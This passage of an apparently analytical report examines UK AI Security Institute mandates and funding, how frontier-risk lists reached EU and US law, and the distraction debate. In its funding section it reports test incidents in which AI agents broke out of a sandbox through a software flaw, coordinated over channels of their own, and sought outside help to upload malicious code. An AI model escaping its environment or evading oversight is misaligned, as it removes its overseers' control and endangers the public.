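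The summit arguably deserves more credit than this. The taskforce hired people to study frontier models, the institute inherited them, and the first tests it published were the ones they knew how to do. Societal impacts were in the mandate but never central to the institute's research, so a minister could remove bias from the mandate in 2025 and say, without much exaggeration, that the work would stay the same. The revised mandate is also closer to the scope document of September 2023 than the founding mandate was. Ministers again assigned bias to others and kept misuse and loss of control, using much the same argument about a division of labour. Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government in October 2025, said that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use.

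National politics probably determined when the mandates narrowed and which words ministers wanted removed, but decisions in 2023 had made bias the easiest part of the British institute's work to drop. If the summit had not happened, a new government might have faced a team of discrimination experts with allies and a record of results. The broad mandate might also have stayed on paper for years without the elections, with little work done under it. Politics seems to explain more of the American case, since the same administration removed both fairness from NIST's instructions and loss of control from the centre's stated tasks.

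### Moved closer to the prime minister, still without powers

When DSIT was broken up in July 2026, the British institute moved into the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, where a new AI taskforce serves the prime minister. Ball (2026) argues in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that the reorganisation scattered AI policy so widely that perhaps no one would be able to grasp it. The institute did comparatively well, keeping its identity and gaining a more powerful home. In October the government promised it a further £120 million (Hürriyet Daily News, *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*).

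Its work has meanwhile moved further towards autonomous systems. In a press release of 12 October 2026, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, the Cabinet Office announced that the institute was working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which carry out complex tasks with little supervision. Ministers also named loss of control as a risk to hospitals and utilities. Emergency planners were now considering this risk, which the 2023 launch announcement had described as the least likely of the dangers it listed.

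Access to models remains the weak point. On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The administration wanted to make sure the systems were secure before companies shared them with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported on 12 October that the administration had reversed the request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days in which the institute had no access, and conclude that it can no longer take its privileged position for granted.

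Britain's government had already said, in its reply to the science committee, that it would put the institute on a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary collaboration with developers (SCL, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*). Yet *Guardrails for growth*, a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November 2026, still lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British law. The committee praises the institute's expertise but notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

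## Public money for frontier risks and for other AI harms

The British institute has no statutory powers, but its budget is published, so its funding is easier to follow than that of most similar bodies. It started with the £100 million that ministers had given the taskforce. In the June 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets several years ahead, the institute received £240 million of the £2 billion set aside for the government's AI action plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. That October, DSIT (2025) published yearly figures of £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that until 2029/30.

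This was a 9% cut followed by a freeze. DSIT described the money as enough to maintain current operations. Inflation would reduce its value further, and at 2% a year the final year's £60 million would buy about what £56.5 million bought three years earlier.

Of the nine organisations and programmes DSIT listed in the same plan, only two were due to receive less in 2026/27 than in the year before. One was Britain's contribution to EU research programmes, which fell partly because an old guarantee scheme was ending. The other was the AI Security Institute, which accounted for about 0.4% of the plan's £55.4 billion. Two years after the Bletchley Park summit, frontier risks had a secure but very small place in the research budget, and ministers weren't planning to enlarge it.

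On 24 October 2026, the chancellor, John Healey, announced an additional £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That equals two years of the institute's planned budget.

### How big the jump is

HM Treasury attached no number of years to the £120 million, and the size of the jump depends on it. Three ways of spreading the money give quite different answers:

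| How the £120 million is spread | Budget before | Budget after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in 2027/28 | £60m | £180m | +200%, then −67% a year later |
| Evenly over the three years from 2027/28 | £60m | £100m | +67%, then no change |
| Evenly over the four years from 2026/27 | £66m | £90m | +36%, then no change |

The institute's grant seems most likely to cover three years. The existing plan has three full years left after the current one, and a smaller grant in the same package, for research on AI's economic effects, also covers three years, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). If the institute's grant does cover three years, its budget falls 9%, from £66 million to £60 million, then rises 67% to £100 million a year for three years.

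That looks like the pattern Baumgartner and Jones describe, in which a budget barely changes and then jumps. But the four identical figures of £60 million are weaker evidence of stability than they seem, because they came from one decision in 2025 rather than four separate decisions by ministers to leave the budget alone. They are also plans. DSIT warned that its figures were a guide and might not match what it eventually spent, and it kept the right to move money between years and programmes.

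How the money is spread over the years also affects how the institute can use it. With £100 million a year, it can hire researchers. If most of the money arrives in one year and then stops, it makes more sense to spend it on computers and outside contracts, and the institute will be about the same size in 2030 as it would have been without the money.

### The rest of the October package

The institute's £120 million was part of a much larger announcement. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) put the whole package at around £600 million. Healey added more in his Budget speech four days later, and Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, gave a new total of more than £700 million. These are the parts that concern risks:

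| Item | Sum | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | £100m for a laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats; £65m for surveillance and medical countermeasures |
| AI Security Institute | £120m | Testing, research and technical standards |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70m | AI tools that look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure |
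| National Cyber Shield | £60m | AI agents for cyber defence, including a £25m fund for British firms |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | Detecting and responding to AI systems that escape their intended controls |
| Cyber security in public services | £24m | Hospitals, schools and local authorities |
| Research on AI and the economy | £23m over three years | The AI Economics Institute |

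The first six items total £479 million. HM Treasury also promised £10 million a year to study how AI will reshape jobs and industry. This probably overlaps with the £23 million. Reuters described that sum, just under £8 million a year, as extra money, so the £10 million may be the new annual total. Over three years, ministers promised about £16 for security for every £1 for studying AI's effects on work.

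That ratio overstates the money for frontier risks. The biosecurity laboratory will use AI to find dangerous pathogens, including those that were not made with AI. Medical countermeasures work equally well against a natural outbreak, and better cyber security also protects hospitals from ordinary criminals. Only the institute and the agentic unit deal mainly with the dangers of the models themselves. Together they receive £160 million, or about £5 for every £1 on jobs, so the funding still clearly favours frontier risks over jobs.

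Some of the money may also not be new. On 7 September, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told parliament that the government's Defence Investment Plan already included £115 million for two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one on responding to incidents with AI agents (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). Two of the October items cover the same subjects. If the October figures include the earlier commitment, the new security money falls from £479 million to £364 million. The institute's £120 million would be unaffected, since the September programmes were separate from it.

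OpenAI and Anthropic have also offered the biosecurity laboratory up to £100 million each, mostly in credits for using their models, together with trusted access to the models and, from Anthropic, technical support. This is up to twice the public money for the laboratory, but credits are worth their list price only to a user who would have paid it, and they cost the companies much less to provide. The contributions also give the state another reason to stay on good terms with two firms whose models another part of the state is testing.

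None of the items that Reuters and EconoTimes listed is meant to address discrimination, misinformation or privacy. The rest of the money is for industry: £60 million for a fund that invests in British AI companies, another £60 million for research and procurement, £30 million for regional mayors, £18 million for a chip design academy, and £15 million for a prize that will go first to uses of AI in healthcare.

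### What the regulators got

The 2023 white paper relied on existing regulators, such as those for data protection, equality, medicines and workplace safety, but at first gave them no new money. In February 2024, three months after the Bletchley Park summit, the government promised a one-off £10 million to help regulators build up their expertise and tools. Split equally among the dozen or so main regulators, that would have been less than £1 million each. The institute was due to spend as much as the full £10 million in two months of 2025/26.

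The House of Commons science committee called the £10 million "clearly insufficient" that May, which seems right. The regulators also had a larger task than the institute in one respect. The institute tests a few dozen models from a handful of companies, while regulators have to follow how thousands of employers, landlords, banks and public offices use them.

Work on bias had even less dedicated funding. When the institute dropped the subject, Kyle pointed MPs to the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which the government had launched in October 2023 with up to £400,000, a little over two days of the institute's budget. Even allowing for his department's work on AI assurance, it is hard to conclude that the government transferred the effort along with the subject.

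Some money for societal harms came through the institute. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers announced £8.5 million for research on what they called systemic AI safety, meaning how society can withstand harms such as deepfakes, misinformation and disruption at work. A year later the institute launched a fund of about £15 million, with contributions from companies and charities, for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. The sums are of similar size, so the institute's grants were more balanced than its critics tend to allow, though grants were a small part of its budget.

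### The United States, Canada and the European Union

No other government has funded a testing institute on this scale, and some of the larger figures are for money that was requested but never received.

| Government | Body | Sum | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | £60m a year to 2029/30 | Planned in 2025 |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | £120m extra | Announced in October 2026 |
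| United States | AI Safety Institute | Up to $10m for 2024 | Approved by Congress |
| United States | AI Safety Institute | About $50m for 2025 | Requested by President Biden; Congress did not provide it |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50m over five years | In the 2024 federal budget |
| European Union | AI Office | €46.5m at the start | Moved from existing programmes |

In the United States, the president requests a budget, but Congress decides spending in two steps. An authorisation law permits a programme, and an appropriation provides the money. In March 2024 Congress let the new American institute have up to $10 million. Biden asked for nearly five times as much for the following year, but Congress passed a stopgap law that mostly extended the old spending levels. The institute got another $10 million in July 2024 from a federal fund for modernising government technology.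 The bill that the House science committee advanced in June 2026 would authorise funding for the institute's successor, but even if it becomes law, the successor will still need an appropriation.

The American figures are evidence against the simple explanation that the summit's agenda drew money. The United States announced its institute during the Bletchley Park summit, then gave it enough to cover about two months of the British institute's spending.

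Canada offers the best comparison of funding for frontier risks and for other AI harms, because a single budget covered both. In April 2024 the Canadian government promised C$50 million for a safety institute and another C$50 million for training workers whose jobs AI might disrupt. It also promised C$5.1 million for a commissioner to enforce a planned AI law, which Parliament never passed. Each C$50 million item was a fortieth of the C$2 billion for computing capacity in the same budget. Canada signed the Bletchley Declaration and founded an institute on the British model, but it still gave jobs as much as frontier risks, so the summit's ranking of risks evidently didn't bind a participant's finance ministry.

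The EU's AI Office is harder to classify because its budget doesn't separate out spending on frontier risks. Its first €46.5 million came from existing EU programmes. The office also promotes the use of AI, and only one of its units is devoted to safety. In 2025 it invited bids worth about €9 million for outside help with evaluating general-purpose models. The work covered the risks on the summit's list, which were biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control, as well as manipulation and wider social risks, which were mostly not on the list.

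### Why British spending rose in 2026

The obvious explanation for the October increase is that AI systems had frightened the government that summer. In his September statement, Narayan described several incidents, reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute, in which AI agents left to work alone on a task for hours or days did things their operators had not intended. One agent exploited an unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. Hundreds of agents set up their own communication channels and coordinated over several days. Some agents tried to get people outside to act for them, for example by uploading malicious code to the internet.

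These incidents all happened during testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately lowered. Narayan thought standard security measures and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them, but he also warned of a significant risk to the public and to national security if the technology advanced faster than the means of controlling it. Hürriyet Daily News likewise reported the October funding in the context of the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents and the pressure they put on governments.

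The type of spending fits this explanation well. The National Agentic Security Unit, which will watch for agents outside their controls, responds almost directly to the summer's events. On 12 October, twelve days before the Treasury announced the money, the Cabinet Office had already said that it would look at how organisations could report near misses. The institute is an odder case, because one of the incidents was its own, in a test that allowed its agents to use the internet. It stopped the work, investigated and published the results. Within weeks it had a large increase in funding, presumably because ministers concluded that it needed better facilities rather than fewer tests.

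Growing capabilities are a related but separate explanation. The institute reported in May 2026 that the length of cyber task that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend. At that rate, the length had roughly quadrupled by the time DSIT published its frozen budget in October 2025. Rising capability alone was not enough to move the budget for at least a year, as one would expect from institutional friction. The newest models' jump ahead of the trend may have mattered too, but it came at nearly the same time as the incidents, so the budget figures cannot separate their effects.

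Politics had also changed. Andy Burnham had become prime minister and brought the AI minister into the cabinet. Healey, a former defence secretary, told MPs that the state's role in AI rested on security and sovereignty. Only weeks earlier, the White House had asked American companies to hold back new models from British testers, which made dependence on the United States look riskier. HM Treasury presented the package partly as a way to rely less on foreign technology. That motive explains the chip academy and the investment fund better than it explains the institute, which would still need access to American models whatever its budget.

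The summer's incidents explain the timing of this spending much better than anything that happened at a summit. The strongest argument for crediting the 2023 summit is that a shock sends money to whatever body already exists, and in 2026 the institute, which Narayan traced back to Bletchley Park in his statement, already existed for advanced models. The figures only partly support this argument. About 70% of the £479 million went to programmes other than the institute and public-service cyber security, and several of those were new. The government founded a laboratory, a vulnerability centre and an agent unit in one Budget, so it did not need an institution left over from 2023 in order to spend. The new programmes cover biology, cyber attacks and loss of control, much like the summit's scope document, but officials would have listed the same subjects if they had only read about the summer's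 incidents and the latest tests.

### What a budget leaves out

Spending is a poor guide to how seriously a government takes a harm, because some harms cost more to address than others. To test an advanced model, the institute has to hire people who could earn far more at the companies that built it, rent powerful computers, isolate them securely, and start again when the next model comes out. It has over a hundred technical experts, according to Narayan's *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). An equality regulator that takes one employer to court over a hiring tool may spend a fraction as much and change the behaviour of a whole industry. So a pound spent on discrimination might achieve more than a pound spent on loss of control, which would be a reason both to fund the regulators properly and not to compare totals too literally.

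Work on AI's societal harms is also often not labelled as AI work. Britain's equality regulator has had around £17 million a year to cover every kind of discrimination, and its accounts don't show how much it spends on algorithms. The data protection regulator is funded mostly by fees from organisations that handle personal data. If one of its investigators spends a month on a biased benefits system, that time is not counted as AI spending. Any comparison of labelled budgets will therefore undercount this work. The undercount is difficult to estimate, but it is probably larger for bias and privacy than for biological weapons.

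The lack of an AI label can also hide a loss. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against discrimination at work, had a budget of $455 million in both 2024 and 2025. In January 2025, after the change of administration, it removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website, a change that does not show up in its budget.

Governments can also act against a harm by banning something, which costs them very little. In his speech of 12 October, Narayan said that protecting people from new social harms came first, and gave as examples bans on using AI to make intimate images of people without their consent and on social media for children under 16. Enforcement also needs little from the Treasury, because large online companies pay fees that cover the communications regulator's work on online safety. Measuring government action by spending would therefore give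 these bans almost no weight, even though they are binding, unlike the institute's test results.

However, Narayan's historical example suggests a limit to this defence. He recalled that parliament's laws to protect children in the mills of the Industrial Revolution achieved little until 1833, when the state appointed inspectors to enforce them. There were four inspectors for thousands of mills. He was arguing that Britain needs expert institutions for advanced AI as well as laws, but the argument applies at least as well to biased hiring tools. These were already illegal under equality law before the first AI summit, but someone still has to detect them.

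## How the summit's list of risks reached company policies and law

When the British institute opened in 2023, no British law required developers to act on what its testers found. Since then, three of the dangers on the summit's list (biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control) have entered company policies, EU law and the laws of two US states. The table shows how these documents treat them, along with bias, the societal harm that most often appears beside them.

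| Text | Date | Biological or chemical weapons | Cyber attacks | Loss of control | Bias and discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company pledges to the White House | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | Only as self-replication | Yes |
| Summit scope document | September 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Left to other forums |
| G7 code of conduct | 30 October 2023 | Yes | Yes | Only as self-replication | Yes |
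| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | As "biotechnology" | Yes | Yes | Mentioned, but not as a frontier risk |
| Bletchley statement on safety testing | 2 November 2023 | Not named | Not named | Not named | Only as "societal risks" |
| Seoul company commitments | 21 May 2024 | Not named | Not named | Not named | Only as "societal risks" |
| Seoul ministerial statement | 22 May 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
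| EU AI Act, recital 110 | June 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Only to be considered |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

### What the companies promised

On the second day at Bletchley Park, ten countries, the EU and the leading developers agreed to test new models before and after release. Their agreement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), refers to "national security, safety and societal risks" but names no specific dangers. The cyber, biotechnology and control risks on the summit's list come from the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which a larger group, including China, had adopted the day before.

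The summit had some direct influence on company policies. Shortly before it, the British government published an overview of safety practices for frontier developers. According to a ministerial statement in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI responded by publishing their own policies. But the government had an interest in claiming the credit, and at least Anthropic had started earlier. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, six days before the summit's scope document. The policy already promised stricter safeguards for models that could substantially help with catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of acting autonomously.

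In Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which AGORA's online archive of AI laws and policies reproduces in full as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the Paris summit. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, with examples, and explain how the company would keep its models below them. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if no safeguard could keep it below the thresholds.

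The commitments do not define a severe risk. Ministers partly filled the gap the next day by naming weapons and the evasion of oversight, but their statement, included in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), leaves out cyber attacks. Most of the large developers included cyber attacks in their frameworks anyway. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, covered cyber security, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. Google DeepMind published its own four days before the Seoul summit, covering biosecurity, cyber security, autonomy and AI research. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon followed in February 2025, just before the Paris deadline.

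The Seoul summit therefore explains when the later frameworks appeared much better than it explains what they contain. The deadline still mattered, because a company that missed it had publicly broken a promise. The frameworks also have some effect on what companies do. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with little training make biological weapons.

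The Seoul text also lists eight "best practices", taken from the eight pledges in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), in the same order and often in the same words. Three of the White House pledges mention bias. Companies would test models for it, discuss fairness in their public reports, and prioritize research on avoiding discrimination. The Seoul version omits all three references and keeps only a mention of research on "societal risks".

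The Seoul drafters may have dropped bias partly to save space, since they fit eight pledges into one sentence and also dropped the biological and cyber examples. But they then added thresholds and a duty to publish a framework, and applied both only to severe risks. In July 2023, companies had promised to give five subjects, including bias, "significant attention" in testing. After Seoul, companies had to say at what point a severe risk would stop a release, but they had made no such promise about bias.

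### A missing comma in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, and for AI models. Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Recital 110, in the Act's preamble, explains which risks lawmakers had in mind. Recitals create no duties, but regulators and courts use them to interpret the articles that do.

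According to the European Commission's *Recital 110*, "international approaches" have so far identified a need to pay attention to certain risks. The recital does not name these approaches, but its wording makes them easy to recognise. The first risks it lists are misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase taken word for word from the Bletchley Declaration.

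Nearly all the rest comes from the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, published two days before the Bletchley Park summit. The companies' pledges to the White House had mentioned help with weapons "development, design, acquisition, or use". The G7's drafters dropped a comma, writing "design acquisition", and the same mistake appears in recital 110. Both texts also describe harm to "an entire domain activity", an odd phrase that two groups of drafters are unlikely to have written independently.

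The G7 code drew on the White House pledges. Its passage on cyber attacks repeats theirs almost exactly. Inflection AI, one of the pledging companies, describes the code in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* as building on commitments like those made at the White House.

The summit's own contribution to the AI Act recital was one important phrase, on loss of control. The G7 code covers models that copy themselves or train other models, but it has no general entry for loss of control. The phrase was still new when EU negotiators reached political agreement on the Act, just over five weeks after the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration. The recital also lists bias, discrimination, disinformation and privacy, all of which are in the G7 code. Anyone who read only the recital would conclude that EU lawmakers had adopted a broad list.

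### The short list in the Code of Practice

Lawmakers left the details to a code of practice, which a company can sign to help show that it complies with the Act. Independent experts drafted it, and the final version appeared in July 2025. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) specifies four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

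- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents.
- Loss of control.
- Large-scale, sophisticated cyber attacks.
- Harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour across large populations or among powerful decision-makers.

For each of these risks, the company must imagine how the harm could happen, test the model, estimate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must add safeguards and start the assessment again. In most cases it must also bring in independent evaluators. The code suggests allowing at least 20 working days for most tests. The company then reports to the EU's AI Office.

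Discrimination has a weaker position. The code lists five broad types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights. It gives non-discrimination, privacy, child abuse imagery and about a dozen other subjects as examples for companies to consider when they look for further systemic risks. To qualify, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. It is hard to show that bias meets the first condition because older and weaker models discriminate too. Each company decides for itself whether a risk qualifies.

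The code's drafters had earlier made assessing the risk of discrimination compulsory, but they moved it to an optional list in the third draft, in March 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*. The article also cites a public letter in which the Act's lead negotiators objected that they had never meant assessments of risks to fundamental rights to be voluntary. Center for Democracy & Technology's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter from civil society groups, added that the draft had downgraded child abuse material and intimate images shared without consent.

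The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) quotes the drafters' justification that the optional risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". The British government had made the same argument in its scope document for the Bletchley Park summit, though nothing indicates that the drafters took it from there.

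The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation, replied that the other laws do not fully cover the models. Most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to finished systems, and a company that builds one on somebody else's model may be unable to remove bias from that model. The EU's Digital Services Act requires assessments of risks to rights, but only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The organisation also cited research in which larger models processed African American English better but showed more prejudice against its speakers. This is its best argument because it uses the drafters' own test for a systemic risk, which some bias should pass if bias can grow with capability. One dialect is a narrow basis for a general rule, but it is enough to show that the drafters could not assume that bias does not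 grow with capability.

The code cites recital 110 and its "international approaches" as support for the short list. But the recital includes discrimination among the risks those approaches identified, so the citation cannot explain why the code leaves it out. The drafters selected from a broad international list based on their reading of the Act's definition of systemic risk, which emphasizes the most advanced capabilities. Their list still resembles the summit's scope document more than it does the recital. The main difference from the scope document is that the code includes manipulation, which brings back part of the misinformation problem that the British government had assigned to others.

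Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta, which had signed the Seoul commitments, refused to sign. The code has begun to shape the company frameworks that preceded it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template from a non-profit that tests AI models, draws mainly on the EU code and secondarily on elements common to existing company policies.

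### California and New York

American states reached a similar list of risks through their own legislation. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), calls it the first American law on the safety of frontier AI.

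SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the strictest duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of their risk assessments for internal use of the models. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law protects whistleblowers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from large developers.

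A catastrophic risk, under the law, is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of these:

- Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- A cyber attack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
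- A model that evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition excludes discrimination, since a model that unfairly rejected a million job applicants would kill nobody and destroy no property. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, late changes to the bill also added exemptions, such as for cases where a model only repeats information already public in much the same form. The companies had told the White House in 2023 that their pledges would last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. SB 53 covers the weapons, cyber and control parts of those pledges, but none of the promises about bias.

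SB 53 is mainly a law about disclosure. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, had an earlier bill that would have gone further, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The advocacy group has a point, since the law gives no official the right to test a model. But a large developer can be fined for breaking the rules in its own published framework.

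New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version covered harm to at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage, caused by weapons of mass destruction or by a model's unsupervised criminal conduct, and barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. Large developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them, and fines will rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

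The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and his advisers to draft legislation that would override them. The order cited Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination as its example of a harmful state rule. The order cannot repeal state laws, and proposals to override them were still circulating in Congress in October 2026.

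### Was the summit the source?

The evidence is much stronger for some links in this chain than for others. A few texts cite their sources, several copy them without citation, and some only resemble one another.

| From | To | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| British overview of safety practices | Company policies of autumn 2023 | A minister's statement; one policy came earlier |
| White House pledges | G7 code | A company's statement; shared wording |
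| White House pledges | Seoul "best practices" | The same eight points in the same order |
| G7 code | Recital 110 | Near-identical wording, including a mistake |
| Bletchley Declaration | Recital 110 | One identical phrase |
| Recital 110 | EU Code of Practice | Citation |
| Seoul commitments | Company frameworks of 2025 | A promise with a deadline |
| California's expert report | SB 53 | Citation |
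| Any summit text | SB 53's definition of risk | Similar content only |

The last link, to California's law, is the weakest. The legislature's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), cite the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which experts wrote at Newsom's request. That report discusses bias, job losses and privacy as well as weapons, under the same three headings as the International AI Safety Report. So the International AI Safety Report, a product of the summit, may have influenced California, but it covered a broad range of risks, and legislators narrowed it. Wiener had also announced his first outline of a frontier AI law on 13 September 2023, twelve days before Britain published the summit's scope.

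A common source more likely explains the core of the list. In May 2023, a month before Sunak announced the summit, Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues published a paper on testing models for extreme risks. They wanted developers to test for capabilities including cyber attacks, acquiring weapons, self-proliferation, and persuasion and manipulation. The summit's scope document did not put manipulation first, but it became the fourth compulsory risk in the EU code. Two of the paper's co-authors, Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, later helped lead the drafting of that code as a chair and a vice-chair respectively.

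The Center for AI Safety organised the one-sentence letter on extinction, and its sister organisation co-sponsored the US bill that Newsom vetoed. The legal thresholds have similar origins. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* cites 2023 research papers, including Shevlane's and one led by Anderljung, for the idea of tying extra scrutiny to the computing power used in training.

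The EU's recital would probably have included weapons, cyber attacks and self-replicating models even without the summit, because the G7 had already listed them. The code's drafters might well have added loss of control themselves. The summits' clearest effect on rules was to give companies a deadline in Seoul, which probably mattered most for developers that had been slow to write a framework. SB 53 later required the largest developers to publish a framework, although a legislature could have taken the idea directly from Anthropic or OpenAI.

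Britain itself does not fit the view that the summit's list produced laws. The House of Lords Library describes the country's principles on loss of control as non-statutory and says Britain adopted them by signing international declarations. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, the government elected in 2024 promised to regulate the development of the most powerful models but had not done so when the paper was written in 2025. In November 2026, MPs were still pointing out that this regulation was missing.

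## Whether attention to extreme risks crowds out attention to other harms

Discrimination received less attention in several documents that followed the first summit. British ministers removed bias from their institute's mandate, and the EU code's drafters made considering it optional. Critics had predicted something like this in 2023, when they said that talk of human extinction took attention away from the harms AI was already causing, a claim researchers call the distraction hypothesis. The decline in attention is real, but it is much harder to establish that talk of extinction caused it.

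### What the critics claimed

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research, left Google to warn that AI might one day threaten humanity. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, told Fast Company that his alarm was a distraction from more pressing threats. In June she described fears of extinction as a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" that hijacked the debate about what regulation should solve. The same month the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In October the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, said more specifically that ranking hypothetical dangers above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

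Other critics applied the argument to the summit itself. Two days before it opened, more than 100 organisations, including trade unions, Amnesty International and Mozilla, wrote to Rishi Sunak. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes their examples of existing harms, such as being "fired from your job by algorithm" or discredited predictive policing. The organisations argued that dealing with these problems would lay the foundations for managing future ones, so they objected to the order of priorities as much as to the summit's subject. Greg Clark, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, also worried that a focus on global frontier risks might draw attention away from bias and misinformation at home, according to PoliticsHome's *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government's AI Safety Summit*.

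Some of the criticism came from the technology industry. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned in November 2023 that speculative predictions could crowd out attention to more immediate challenges. This makes it harder to argue that technology companies as a group promoted fears of extinction to escape regulation, since one of the largest wanted less focus on those fears.

In *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He suggests the record of commercial aviation, which he puts at about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that might kill everyone. He also asks why governments should not care about both kinds of risk, since regulators will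 have to deal with both. Price makes a good case for giving extreme risks some attention, but he doesn't show that other harms would still get attention, so someone could accept his principle and still agree with Buolamwini about what happens in a legislature.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, breaks the distraction argument into steps. According to the argument, talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms through effects such as more hype and investment in AI and more prominence for technology executives. Each step needs its own evidence that the effect occurred, that talk of existential risk caused it, and that it distracts people. A simpler explanation for the investment is that ChatGPT attracted the money, which then gave people more reason to be afraid. The argument about executives is stronger, because an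 executive who resists regulation and recommends self-regulation could well divert attention from current harms.

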